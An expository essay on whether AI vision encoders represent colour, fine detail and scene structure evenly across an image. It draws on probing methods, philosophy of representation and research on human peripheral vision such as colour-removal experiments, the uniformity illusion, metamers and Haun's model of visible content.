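# Do AI vision systems represent colour, detail and scene structure across the whole image?

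## What it means for a representation to be rich or uniform

An AI vision system turns an image into internal states called representations. These are long lists of numbers that later parts of the system use to name objects, steer a vehicle or answer questions about the picture. A representation may contain a lot of information about one part of a scene and almost none about another, even when the photograph is sharp throughout. So people can't tell from the photograph whether the representation preserves colour, fine detail and layout equally well at every location. This question matters most for systems that sample some parts of an image more finely than others, as the human eye does.

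Suppose a delivery robot's camera points down a street. The camera samples a shop sign in the middle of the view finely, and farther from the sign each sample covers a larger piece of the street. A pedestrian in a red coat stands at the far left, where the whole coat falls within three or four samples. Does the robot's vision system represent the coat's colour? The samples may have averaged the coat with the brick wall behind it, losing the colour before any processing began. The samples may have been red enough, but the network dropped the colour because it did not help with driving. The colour may survive in the internal state, but nothing later in the system uses it. Or the state may hold the wrong colour because most coats in the training images were dark. The robot stops for the pedestrian in all four cases, so its behaviour on the street does not distinguish them.

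### The parts of a vision model

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The encoder is the network that turns this grid into internal states. In a vision transformer, a widely used design, the encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. Commonly, the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all, each with 768 colour values. The encoder converts each patch into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called a patch token, then revises all the tokens over a series of layers.

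Tokens exchange information through a step called attention. For each token the network computes a set of weights over all the tokens, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the token. Despite the name, heavy weights on one region don't mean that the encoder sampled it more closely, since an encoder can assign them after sampling the entire image on an even grid.

Because of this mixing, a token's position is at best a rough guide to which part of the scene it holds information about. After a few layers, the token that began as a square of red coat also holds information from elsewhere in the street, and information about the coat may have moved into tokens that began as pavement. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. In a standard vision transformer, every token's receptive field covers the whole image from the first attention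 step onwards. In convolutional networks, an older design that passes small filters over the image, receptive fields start small and grow from layer to layer.

The grid can be uneven. A foveated system samples finely around one point and more coarsely with distance from it. It is named after the fovea, the small central area of the human retina where vision is sharpest.

### Measuring content one location at a time

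The content of a state is what it specifies about the scene. Philosophers call the numbers that carry this content its vehicle. A simple way to compare content across an image is to ask how well someone could recover a quality *q*, such as colour, at each location *x* from the internal state alone.

Information theory supplies a scale. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned philosophers' criteria for representation into procedures for testing language models, and much of the machinery carries over to images. As a starting point Harding uses the mutual information between a property Z and a state h:

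I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the entropy of the property, or the uncertainty about it before one knows the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the coat is equally likely to be any of eight colours, so the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. If the state narrows the choice to two equally likely colours, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the state has supplied 2 bits of information. Dividing these 2 bits by the initial 3 gives a score R(*q*, *x*) of two thirds. A score of 0 means that the state gives no information about the property, and a score of 1 means that it fully determines the property.

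A score like this describes how an encoder handles many images. It makes no sense for one image because, as Harding points out, a single fixed vector has no mutual information with anything; an individual message is informative only relative to a way of decoding the whole set of messages. Saying that the robot's encoder keeps colour at the left edge means that, over many street scenes, differences in colour there produce recoverable differences in the state.

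Mutual information also ignores how hard it is to recover a property from a state. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language model computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing can never add information. By the same reasoning, an encoder that only shuffled the pixels according to a fixed rule would score a perfect 1 everywhere, for every quality that the image determines, so the score can't show whether an encoder makes those qualities easier to recover. Restricting the decoders addresses this problem. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a formal set-up in which the researcher chooses a family of functions that map a state to a probability distribution over the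 property's possible values, fits one of them on a training set, and scores it on a separate set. A small predictor trained this way on frozen states is called a probe, and its score depends partly on the chosen family.

Content is rich in a quality if R is high at most locations, and uniform in that quality if R varies little from one location to another. "High" and "little" need thresholds, which can't be derived from the mathematics. The philosopher Ian Phillips makes a related complaint about research on human experience in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*. He argues that "rich" and "sparse" are relative terms, and that a theorist who uses them should explain in what respects something is rich, and richer than what. One workable solution is to set an absolute threshold for each quality before looking at the results.

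If each location is equally likely to have any of 64 colours, there are 6 bits of uncertainty about its colour. In this example, a representation is rich if it recovers at least 4 bits for most of the locations, and uniform if the best and worst locations differ by less than 1 bit. Four imaginary states then cover the possible combinations, which are rich and uniform, only rich, only uniform, and neither.

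| What the state keeps | Bits recovered in the central tenth | Bits recovered elsewhere | Rich? | Uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 32 colour groups at every location | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The exact colour in the centre, one of 16 groups elsewhere | 6 | 4 | Yes | No |
| One of two colour groups, light or dark, at every location | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| The exact colour in the centre, nothing elsewhere | 6 | 0 | No | No |

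Neither property implies the other. The state that keeps only light and dark is uniform across the image but poor everywhere, so evidence of uniformity is not evidence of richness. A drop from 6 bits to 4 shows that the edge is worse than the centre, but 4 bits are still enough to distinguish a red coat from a brown one. A state can also be uniform in layout (where the road, the walls and the people are) but very uneven in colour, so each quality needs its own measurement.

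Philosophers of perception use "rich" in another sense, which has caused some confusion. *Rich or Thin?* (Siegel and Byrne, 2015) is a debate about which kinds of property visual experience can present. The Thin View limits them to properties such as colour, shape, texture and motion, while the Rich View adds others, such as being an apple, being edible or being afraid. The dispute does not depend on how much colour or detail there is at each location.

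### Grain

Everything so far depends on how large a "location" is. The grain of a state is the size of the smallest region whose properties it specifies separately. In a foveated system the grain is fine in the centre and coarse at the edge, so whether the system counts as uniform can depend on whether one tests every location at the same grain or each at its own.

Suppose a wall chart is made of squares one unit wide, each red or green at random, so that each square carries 1 bit. A sensor divides the chart into cells, which are one unit wide at the centre and eight units wide at the edge, and stores only the average colour of each cell. The stored state gives the exact colour of every central square. An edge cell covers 64 squares, and its average gives the number of red squares but not their positions, which leaves about 0.01 bits of information about any single square. Measured at a fixed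 grain of one unit, the content is therefore about as far from uniform as it could be.

Now replace the squares at the edge with squares eight units wide, one to a cell. The state gives the colour of each square exactly, at the centre and at the edge alike. The sensor is the same and so is its way of storing colour, yet at each location's own grain the content is uniform. (Squares eight units wide over the whole chart would give the same result, so a fixed grain can also yield a verdict of "uniform" if it is coarse enough.)

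The right standard depends on the question. A fixed grain suits practical questions, such as whether the robot could read a name badge on the far left as well as one in the middle. Testing at the local grain separates a loss of resolution from a loss of colour. If large patches at the edge come out grey, coarse sampling alone cannot explain the loss. Researchers on human vision disagree over the same choice. For example, contributors to the symposium on The Brains Blog disagreed about whether patches enlarged towards the edge of view are a fair test of colour vision there. A grain as large as the red coat is enough to test whether its colour is represented, but testing for its buttons requires a much finer grain.

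### Even sampling, even content, and a scene represented as even

People who say that a system "sees the whole image equally well" may mean any of three things. The first is that the system samples its input evenly, with as many measurements per unit of area at the edge as at the centre. The second is that the content of its states is uniform in the sense just defined. The third is that the system represents the scene as evenly detailed. This last claim is about one particular piece of content, namely that the street has as much going on at its margins as in the middle.

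How evenly a system samples an image does not determine how evenly it represents the content. An ordinary camera delivers a regular grid of pixels, but an encoder trained only to name the object in the middle of the picture may not keep the colours at the margins, because the task does not require them. A foveated camera samples unevenly, but a system that points it at different parts of the street in turn and stores the results may end up with equally good information about all of them.

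The claim about representing a scene *as* even is the hardest to distinguish from the related claims, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats it most clearly. In *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, Dennett (1992) attacked the habit of saying that the brain "fills in" what the eyes fail to deliver. He starts with a line drawing of a parrot. One can colour it with crayons, write a number in each region, as in a painting-by-numbers kit, or store a colour value for every pixel, which is a bitmap. The numbered drawing labels each region once and leaves the rest of it blank, but the colour of any spot in the region can be worked out from the label. The numbered drawing and the bitmap can therefore have the same content although their vehicles look nothing alike. In Dennett's words, "you don't need a homogeneous representation to represent a property as homogeneous". He makes a parallel point about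 time with a sentence stating that the moon travels round the earth in an ellipse, which represents continuous motion without being a continuous representation of it.

The same applies to vision transformers. An encoder could represent a plain blue sky as uniform even if the sky's tokens differ greatly from one another, or if a single token carries the colour of the whole sky. Similar vectors also don't prove that the tokens have the same content.

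In Dennett's best-known example, someone walks into a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. The fovea takes in one or a few portraits, and vision outside the fovea lacks the resolution to tell a portrait from a blob of similar shape. Yet the visitor sees a wall of Marilyns. Dennett thinks it practically certain that the brain contains no array of sharp copies. On his account, the visual system identifies a few portraits, receives no sign that the others differ, and labels the whole region as more of the same. The brain therefore represents the wall as evenly detailed even though the eye samples it very unevenly.

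By the measure above, whether the content of that state is uniform depends on the test images. When every portrait on the wall is the same, a decoder can use the label to recover what is at any location. But if someone has swapped a few portraits near the edge for other faces, the label is wrong there and the decoder recovers the edge much less accurately. A test of uniformity therefore has to use scenes in which the edge varies independently of the centre. Otherwise a system can score well by guessing the edge from the centre. Dennett bases his account of the wallpaper on the known limits of the eye and reports no experiment on it. Elsewhere in the same essay he discusses neon colour spreading, an illusion in which a pink glow appears to fill a region that contains no pink. He treats it as an unsettled empirical question whether the brain attaches one colour label to the region or spreads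 a value across something like pixels.

A system can lack a representation of detail without representing that detail is lacking. The eye's blind spot illustrates the difference. Each retina has a patch with no receptors, where the optic nerve leaves, yet people notice no hole in their view. On Dennett's account, the brain need not fill in the gap, because it never had any process for handling information from that region, and so nothing registers the information as missing. He argues that anyone who concludes that the brain must be supplying the missing piece mistakes "the omission of a representation of absence for the representation of presence".

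This gives four possible states for the coat at the edge of the street. The system can represent the coat as red, falsely represent it as grey, represent it as having a colour that the camera failed to register, or represent the coat without representing anything about its colour. A system in the fourth state has no content from which to report a loss of colour at the edge, but that doesn't mean it represents the edge as colourful. This distinction matters for vision-language models, in which a language model generates text from an encoder's output. If such a model describes a picture as equally sharp all over, its answer is some evidence of how the model represents the scene, but much weaker evidence that the encoder's content is uniform, because a model whose states include nothing about missing detail could give the same answer.

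### When a state counts as representing something

Machine learning researchers call almost any internal state a representation, but cognitive scientists use the term more strictly. In the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) describes representations as entities inside a system that stand for other things, often outside it, and that help explain how the system performs a task. Harding gives three criteria for this stronger notion, which apply to the activations a system produces over the whole range of inputs for a task: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

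The measure R already expresses the information test. Harding counts the test as passed when a researcher can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average error on unseen inputs stays below a set threshold. A probe's error (its cross-entropy loss) can never on average be smaller than the true remaining uncertainty H(Z | h), so a successful probe guarantees that the information is there. An unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because the probe itself may be inadequate.

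This test is easy to pass. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, stresses that any internal state correlates with a great many conditions at once. He describes a toy vehicle that moves along a line until it reaches a power source, using an internal component that tracks its position. If light falls on the workbench from one side, the same component also correlates with the brightness at the vehicle's location. Shea holds that the component represents position, because the correlation with position directly explains how the vehicle gets to the power source, while the correlation with brightness explains it only given the further fact that brightness varies along the bench. Similarly, a state that correlates with the coat's redness may correlate just as well with the reddish light of a sunset falling on that side of the street. Someone who claims that the system represents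 colour has to say whether they mean the colour of the coat's surface or the colour of the light that reached the camera.

A use test cuts down the candidates. Harding frames it as a counterfactual: if one reduced the information that an activation bears about the property, and left the activation otherwise unchanged, the system's output would get worse. Both halves are hard to achieve. Researchers know every arithmetical step that the later layers perform, but they do not know in what form those layers pick up a property such as colour. Harding's answer is to let probes stand in for the later layers. If g is a probe and a(h) is the altered activation, the alteration must make the probe less certain,

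H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

and must do so for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. The other difficulty is that one vector carries many properties. An alteration meant to remove the redness of the coat might also remove its brightness, or the evidence that the thing is a coat at all, and then a drop in performance would say little about colour.

The parts of an image about which a system carries information can differ considerably from the parts where it uses that information. The robot's states might carry colour equally well at every location while its driving depends on colour only near the middle, where the traffic lights usually are. Its content would be uniform by the information test, but a researcher who altered colour at the edge would see no effect on driving. The result could change if the same robot had to find a person in a red coat. This fits Harding's framework,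 which defines representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts such relativity for particular applications but argues that a general account should avoid it. It seems hard to avoid when comparing locations, because any experiment on use has to measure damage to some output.

The error test comes from an older problem in philosophy. Smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on Fred Dretske's account, carrying information is factive: a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Information in this sense can't be false, so carrying it isn't enough for a state to mean something. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, quotes Dretske's view that a system's correct states have something close to meaning because the system can also get things wrong. Dretske explained this capacity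 for error in terms of function. A state represents a condition when its function is to indicate that condition, and it can fail to perform that function. Shea adds that correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones explain why it fails, as when someone misses a train because he thought it was earlier than it was. For a network, Harding treats an activation as incorrect when it leads the later layers, working in their usual way, to process the input as if it had a property it lacks. For example, a robot looking for a person in a red coat has misrepresented the coat if it rolls past her because the coat, at the edge of its view, produced the state that black coats normally produce.

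*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the error test redundant beside its own requirements of accuracy and use. *Representation in large language models* goes further and denies that representation or misrepresentation explains success or failure on its own, so criteria for diagnosing representation can omit misrepresentation. That may be right for a general theory, but the error test is useful for questions about evenness because, unlike the other criteria, it distinguishes a state that is wrong about the edge of the image from one that holds no information about it. Both states would give a low score for recovered colour if the errors were haphazard enough, but they need different explanations and probably different repairs.

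All three tests concern what a component of a system does. Shea sets consciousness aside and points to the many representations that guide a person's steps along a pavement without entering awareness. Even if a vision system passed every test for colour at every location of an image, that alone would not show that it experiences colour.

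## Colour and detail in human peripheral vision, and in models of it

Psychologists and philosophers asked how evenly people represent a scene long before anyone asked this about AI systems. Someone looking at a shop sign in the middle of a street sees fine detail only near the sign. Towards the edges of the view, small letters become unreadable and small patches of colour become hard to tell apart. Yet the whole street seems colourful and sharp. Some explanations of this impression concern what the visual system represents, while others concern only what people judge or report about what they see.

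### How vision changes away from the centre of gaze

The decline in colour and detail begins in the retina. Cones, the receptor cells behind colour vision, are densest in the fovea, at the centre of the retina. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review by Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), reports that cone density drops more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees of the visual field. (One degree is about the width of a fingernail at arm's length.) The brain adds to the imbalance, because a large share of the primary visual cortex processes the central part of the view.

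Acuity is the finest pattern of stripes that a person can just detect. Vision scientists describe its decline with a simple rule, which Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, built into a computer model of human vision:

acuity at E = central acuity × E₂ / (E + E₂)

Here E is the eccentricity, or distance from the centre of gaze in degrees, and E₂ is the eccentricity at which acuity falls to half its central value. Haun's values of E₂ are 6.22 degrees for luminance (light against dark) and 1.82 degrees for red against green. At 30 degrees, the rule gives 6.22/36.22, or about 17% of central acuity, for luminance, and 1.82/31.82, or about 6%, for red against green.

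| Eccentricity | Luminance acuity, % of central value | Red-green acuity, % of central value |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 100 |
| 5° | 55 | 27 |
| 10° | 38 | 15 |
| 20° | 24 | 8 |
| 30° | 17 | 6 |

These percentages apply to the finest visible stripes, so they are a poor guide to how well people see large areas of colour. *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020) summarises laboratory evidence that colour sensitivity falls towards the edge of view for small targets, but is nearly as good there as in the centre when experimenters enlarge the targets to make up for the edge's smaller share of cortex. A person may therefore see the red of a plain coat at the edge of view but fail to make out the fine red and green stripes of a scarf.

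Beatson and colleagues argue that the brain does not make up for the limits of peripheral vision by stitching the sharp views from successive glances into a picture of the whole scene. People making a peanut butter sandwich look almost only at the jar, the knife, the bread and their hands, so the image of most of the kitchen never falls on the fovea. People remember roughly three or four objects from one glance to the next, in abstract form. If experimenters delete or rotate an object in a photograph during an eye movement, viewers often miss the change, even when told to watch for changes. Later experiments found that people do combine what they saw before and after an eye movement, sometimes almost optimally, but this may happen only for selected features and objects.

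### Rival explanations of the impression

Dennett holds that the impression is a mistake. His wallpaper example showed how a brain could label a region as more of the same without storing its details. As Beatson and colleagues explain his position, people can get detail from anywhere by moving their eyes or attention, so they wrongly infer that the detail was in their experience all along. In 2016 Dennett, Michael Cohen and Nancy Kanwisher proposed that peripheral experience has somewhat more content than this. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, summarise the proposal as the view that people perceive only a texture-like world wherever they do not focus their attention.

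The philosopher Ned Block thinks that people experience more than they can attend to, remember and report, a view often called overflow. Andrew Haun, Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya defended a related view in the 2017 paper discussed in the symposium on The Brains Blog. Overflow explains how the impression of richness could be correct even though people do badly when asked about the periphery. It is hard to test because experimenters usually learn what people experience by asking them.

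Another possibility is that the brain extrapolates, using what the fovea has picked up and general knowledge of how scenes look to estimate what lies at the edge of the visual field. The brain's states would then specify detail at the edge, but some of it would be a guess.

Hakwan Lau, J. D. Knotts and others argue instead that people's judgements inflate weak peripheral signals. One way to make this precise is signal detection theory, which treats each decision as a comparison between a noisy internal response and a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average responses with and without a stimulus, divided by the spread of the noise.

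Suppose a striped pattern raises the average response from 0 to 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the centre and 2 in the periphery. Sensitivity (d′) is then 2 in the centre and 1 in the periphery. If a person reports a pattern whenever the response exceeds 1.5, then when there is no pattern they will still report one about 7% of the time in the centre and 23% of the time in the periphery. They are therefore more inclined to report a pattern in the periphery, even though they are less sensitive there.

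Beatson and colleagues describe an experiment that researchers have taken as evidence of inflation. Observers judged the tilt of a small striped patch in the periphery, either alone or between two other patches. Neighbours make a peripheral object harder to identify, an effect called crowding. When observers got the tilt wrong, they were more confident if the neighbours were present. Beatson and colleagues object that the experiment did not test central vision, so it cannot show that people are more overconfident about the periphery than about the centre. Overconfidence about the tilt of one patch also differs from an impression that a whole street is colourful.

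The debate remains open. In the July 2026 preprint of their review, Beatson and colleagues wrote that cognitive biases alone cannot explain the richness of peripheral vision, which "reflects genuine perceptual processes". In the version published that September, they softened this to say that biases alone may be insufficient and that perceptual processes may also contribute. They add that several mechanisms could operate together. For example, the brain might store a summary of each peripheral region and use extrapolation to help determine what the summary contains.

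### Removing colour from the edge of the scene

Cohen and colleagues tested how much colour people could lose without noticing. They gave 160 observers virtual reality headsets that showed panoramic videos of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal, across about 90 degrees of the horizontal field. The observers' only task was to look around naturally. Each watched four ordinary 20-second scenes, then a fifth that lost its colour everywhere except in a region around the observer's gaze, which an eye tracker kept centred as the gaze moved. The fifth scene was in full colour for 7 seconds, the peripheral colour faded over the next 5, and it was gone for the last 8.

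The experimenters assigned 40 observers to each of four sizes of coloured region. Colours were complete only within 4 degrees of the centre of gaze and faded steadily to grey at the region's edge. Afterwards, the experimenters asked four increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether the observer had noticed anything different about the colours. They counted someone as unaware only if the person answered no to all four and still denied noticing the effect after seeing it demonstrated.

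| Radius beyond which the scene was grey | Observers who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10 degrees covers less than 5% of the visual field, so close to a third of the observers in that group missed the loss of colour from nearly everything in view. However, 70% noticed it, and the slow fade may have made the loss easier to miss than a sudden one.

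In a second experiment, 20 people who already knew about the effect watched for it and pressed a button when they saw the colour disappear. Cohen and colleagues varied the radius and found that these observers detected the change half the time at about 37.5 degrees. At that setting, a point 20 degrees from the centre of gaze had lost about half its colour, because the fade began at 4 degrees. Attention clearly helped, but even observers who were looking for the change often missed a considerable loss of colour.

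The retina can't explain the failures in the first experiment, because every observer could see the grey periphery when the experimenters put them back into the same scene and pointed it out. Cohen and colleagues think the observers had been unaware of the missing colour, but accept that their method can't rule out that people were aware of it and forgot, or experienced it without being able to report it. *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) argues for the second possibility. Someone's experience can change without their noticing. If their attention is too narrow to catch the loss of colour in the scene, it may also be too narrow to catch the resulting change in their experience.

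The answers also don show whether the observers' visual systems wrongly represented the edge as coloured, registered the grey without passing this on to whatever produces reports, or never represented its colour. The last possibility makes it hard to explain why people saw the change so easily once they attended to it, unless attention itself creates the colour content.

Zhaoping (2026), in *Vision as looking and seeing through a bottleneck*, proposes that peripheral vision mainly selects where to look next, while central vision mainly recognises what is there. This is one possible reason why colour might be present in peripheral vision but go unreported. On this view, a flash of red at the edge of a street could draw a person's eyes even if they could say little about the colours around it.

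### When the centre changes how the edge looks

Testing for extrapolation requires a display whose edge differs from its centre, like those used in *The Uniformity Illusion* (Otten and colleagues, 2017). One display had circles in the middle and other shapes around them. People who kept their eyes on the middle for a few seconds reported that the outer shapes had turned into circles, although nothing on the screen had changed.

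The same thing happened with orientation, brightness, motion, letters and regular patterns. Participants reported a uniform display in 33% to 96% of trials, depending on the feature and on how much the edge differed from the centre. With a larger difference, they reported uniformity less often and it usually took longer to appear. For shades of blue, the rate fell from 96% with a small difference to 51% with a large one. Otten and colleagues also made demonstrations for colour and blur, but did not measure how often they worked.

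People might have clicked the button without really seeing a change. To check, Otten and colleagues ran a version in which participants named the letters at the edge after the display had disappeared and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. When the edge contained mixed letters and the centre was empty, participants correctly reported mixed letters 99% of the time, with an average confidence of 3.34. When the centre contained only Xs, they did so just 19% of the time and mostly said the edge was full of Xs. Their confidence fell to 2.55, so the illusory Xs were perhaps slightly less convincing than something plainly visible.

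These results fit the idea that the brain extends central content outwards. They also fit a more passive explanation, in which the information that distinguishes the edge from the centre fades and the brain has no sign of a difference. Otten and colleagues leave the choice open, but note one observation in favour of an active process. When the centre suddenly changes, the illusory edge seems to persist for a while before it changes too.

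It is unclear how much the illusion explains about ordinary vision. It typically took about one to five seconds of steady gaze to appear, whereas people exploring a scene move their eyes three or four times a second. Still, it shows that a person can report a uniform scene when both the display and the eye's sampling of it are uneven.

### Pictures that look the same

Vision scientists can also study what peripheral vision discards by constructing different images that people can't tell apart. The oldest example comes from colour. A light of one wavelength and a mixture of other wavelengths can look identical because each of the three types of cone responds equally to both, and no later stage of vision can recover the difference. Such pairs are called metamers.

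In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli applied this idea to whole scenes. Their model divides an image into overlapping windows and computes texture statistics in each one. These statistics describe how strongly filters for different orientations and sizes respond, and how their responses vary together. They capture the overall look of gravel or foliage but not the position of each pebble or leaf. Each window's diameter is a fixed fraction *s* of its eccentricity, or distance from the centre of gaze, so with *s* = 0.5, a window at 10 degrees is 5 degrees wide.

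To make a metamer for the model, a computer starts from a different image, such as random noise, and adjusts its pixels until the statistics in every window match those of a photograph. The new image can look badly scrambled when viewed directly. Freeman and Simoncelli estimated that people who kept their gaze on the centre could not tell such images apart until *s* exceeded about 0.5. This value matched the growth of receptive fields in V2, the second main area of the visual cortex. It also matched Bouma's law, a rule of thumb that objects crowd one another over distances of about half their eccentricity. Researchers therefore cited the result as evidence that people experience the periphery as texture.

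Wallis and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. Freeman and Simoncelli's observers had compared synthetic images only with each other, never with the original photograph. Two synthetic images can be hard to tell apart even if both look different from the photograph, as two patches of random noise would. Wallis and colleagues therefore showed people three images in a row, two of them identical, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Some trials compared a photograph with a synthetic version of it.

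At *s* = 0.5, every participant could tell the photographs from the synthetic versions. The largest scale at which participants could not tell them apart averaged 0.36 for images dominated by textures such as grass and fur, and only 0.22 for images with faces, text, buildings and other clear structure. In a second experiment, Wallis and colleagues replaced a circular patch, centred 6 degrees from the centre of gaze, with matching texture. People barely noticed patches with a radius of almost 5 degrees over something like gravel, but easily noticed large patches that broke up an object. Texture statistics at the scale of V2 therefore leave out something that people see in the periphery. Wallis and colleagues suspect that the statistics fail to capture how vision groups edges and divides a scene into objects.

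How fine a detail peripheral vision can distinguish depends on the feature being measured as well as on eccentricity. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that use simpler features than earlier work. One averages only luminance in each window, and the other also averages the strength of patterns at different sizes and orientations. When people compared synthetic images with the originals, the critical value of *s* was about 0.016 for luminance and 0.06 for pattern strength, which correspond to windows about 0.3 and 1.2 degrees wide at 20 degrees from the centre of gaze.

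The critical value also depends on which images people compare. For the pattern model, it rose from about 0.06 to 0.25 when people compared two synthetic images made from random noise. That comparison alone would lead researchers to conclude that the periphery discards far more than it does. Unlike Wallis and colleagues, Broderick and colleagues found that the critical value varied little from image to image, although an image's content strongly affected how visible larger distortions were. All their images were greyscale, so these values don't measure how finely the periphery represents colour. Researchers can also use this technique on artificial networks, by matching the networks' internal responses directly.

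### Measuring the content of a model of human vision

Researchers have to infer the content of human perception from observers' answers. Haun instead built an artificial model with the known limits of human vision and measured what its internal responses specified about real scenes. He was challenging the argument that peripheral vision is too insensitive to support colourful or sharp experience, and that our impression of such experience must therefore be an illusion.

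The model begins with the contrast needed to detect stripes of frequency *f*, in cycles per degree, at eccentricity E. Leaving aside a correction for very broad stripes, this threshold is

t(f, E) = t₀ exp[(f / f₀) × (E + E₂) / E₂]

where t₀ and f₀ are constants for each colour channel. Setting t to 1, which is full contrast, and solving for *f* gives the acuity rule above. The equation also says that eccentricity acts only by multiplying the frequency. At 30 degrees the multiplier is 5.8 for luminance, so stripes 5.8 times as wide as those in the centre have the same threshold. For red and green the multiplier is 17.5.

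Haun then placed a set of filters at every location in the visual field. Each filter responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation in one of three channels: luminance, red-green or blue-yellow. At each of four orientations, the luminance channel has filters of four sizes, tuned to a third, a sixth, a twelfth and a twenty-fourth of the finest frequency visible at that location, and each colour channel has filters of three sizes. This makes 40 oriented filters at every location, plus a component for very broad variations. The filters become larger towards the edge of the visual field, but the set is otherwise the same everywhere.

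Each filter converts the contrast *c* it receives into a sensitivity value:

d′ = 30 c^2.4 / (z² + Σc²)

The constant z sets the filter's threshold, and the sum covers all four orientations. (Haun also multiplies *c* by a gain for each channel.) At high contrast z hardly matters. With a gain of 1 and only one orientation present, a pattern at 50% contrast produces a d′ of 22.7 in a filter with a threshold of 1% contrast and 22.0 in one with a threshold of 5%. Filters that differ fivefold in sensitivity to faint patterns therefore respond almost equally to this one. People show a similar effect, called contrast constancy. The effect matters for peripheral vision because natural scenes contain a lot of high contrast, most of it far above the threshold even in the periphery.

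Haun checked the model against published measurements of human contrast sensitivity and acuity, and its results were generally very close to them. He then ran it on 100 colourful panoramic photographs from Wikipedia's featured pictures. Each was cropped to 1,536 by 1,536 pixels and treated as a field 32 degrees square, running from 1 degree left of the point of gaze to 31 degrees right of it. He mostly left out nearly monochrome scenes such as deserts and snowy mountains, so the results apply to scenes with plenty of colour.

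To turn the responses back into a picture, Haun weighted each filter's contribution by how reliably it distinguished a real pattern from noise. The weight is Φ(d′/2) − Φ(−d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.38 for a d′ of 1 and 0.95 for a d′ of 4. Haun calls the sum of the weighted contributions the "visible image". It looks like the original with less resolution towards the edge. Haun warns against judging its colours by eye, because the viewer's own peripheral vision would degrade the edges a second time.

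He measured colourfulness in two ways. One was saturation, or how vivid the colours were. The other was hue entropy, which is high when a region contains many different hues in similar amounts:

H = −Σ p(hue) log₂ p(hue)

The sum runs over 256 hue categories, so its maximum is 8 bits, and it ignores pixels with a saturation of 0.2 or less. Haun computed H inside a circular window moved outwards from the centre in 1-degree steps. Under one sampling rule, the window grew with eccentricity at roughly the same rate as the region a person can single out with attention, while under the other its radius stayed at 3.75 degrees.

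Hue entropy was around 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally common hues. With the growing window, it rose by about 0.01 bits per degree of eccentricity, and saturation hardly changed. With the fixed window, hue entropy fell by about 0.04 bits per degree, and the most vivid colours became gradually less saturated towards the edge. Haun considers the fixed window unrealistic for human observers and describes the overall relationship between colourfulness and eccentricity as negligible.

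That description slightly overstates the result for the fixed window. Over 30 degrees, a loss of 0.04 bits per degree adds up to 1.2 bits, enough to reduce 16 equally common hues to about 7. The edge would still be colourful, so this is good evidence that the model's content is rich, but weaker evidence that it is uniform. Hue entropy also measures only the variety of hues, so a visible image with the wrong hues could score just as high. A stricter test would compare the hues at each location with those in the original photograph.

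To assess sharpness, Haun checked whether a feature activated luminance filters of every size at its location. He multiplied together the reliability weights of the filters with the same orientation and called the product filter completeness. A value above 0.96, which requires a weight of about 0.99 from each of the four filters, counted as a sharp edge. Sharp edges became somewhat more common towards the periphery under both sampling rules, because a moderately blurred edge does not activate the finest central filters but can activate all the filters in the periphery, which are larger.

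This definition makes sharpness relative to the local limit of vision. Haun defends it with a comparison from the psychologist Stuart Anstis, that the world doesn't look blurred to people just because they can't see bacteria without a microscope. In experiments from the 1990s, people matched a blurred edge in the periphery to a less blurred one in the centre, which fits the general idea that they judge sharpness this way. But when Haun added a model of perceived blur, it generally made peripheral edges even sharper than people had judged them to be.

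Haun also simulated a lack of attention by cutting the maximum response of every filter by 25%. Average hue entropy fell only from 4.31 to 4.25 bits, and the saturation of the most vivid colours from 0.54 to 0.51. The density of sharp edges fell more, from around 0.27 to 0.21. If inattention has a similar effect in people, the observers in the virtual reality experiment probably had plenty of information about peripheral colour at an early stage of vision, and their failure to notice its loss arose at a later stage. Haun acknowledges that his results don't rule out a further mechanism that makes attention necessary for experiencing colour.

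### How much of the uniformity comes from the design

Much of Haun's result follows from how he built the model. Apart from scale, its structure is the same at every location. Natural scenes are roughly scale invariant, meaning that on average they contain similar amounts of structure at every size. A large filter at the edge is therefore about as likely to respond as a small filter in the centre. When the responses are measured in windows that also grow with eccentricity, one should expect nearly uniform statistics.

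The result still counts against the argument that Haun set out to refute. His model's acuity and contrast sensitivity decline as a person's do, including the steeper decline for colour, yet its visible images are colourful at the edge. Declining sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself entail a colourless periphery. Some of the outcome was also not built into the model. The colour filters grow faster than the luminance filters, and the fixed window could have shown colour collapsing, but it showed a moderate decline.

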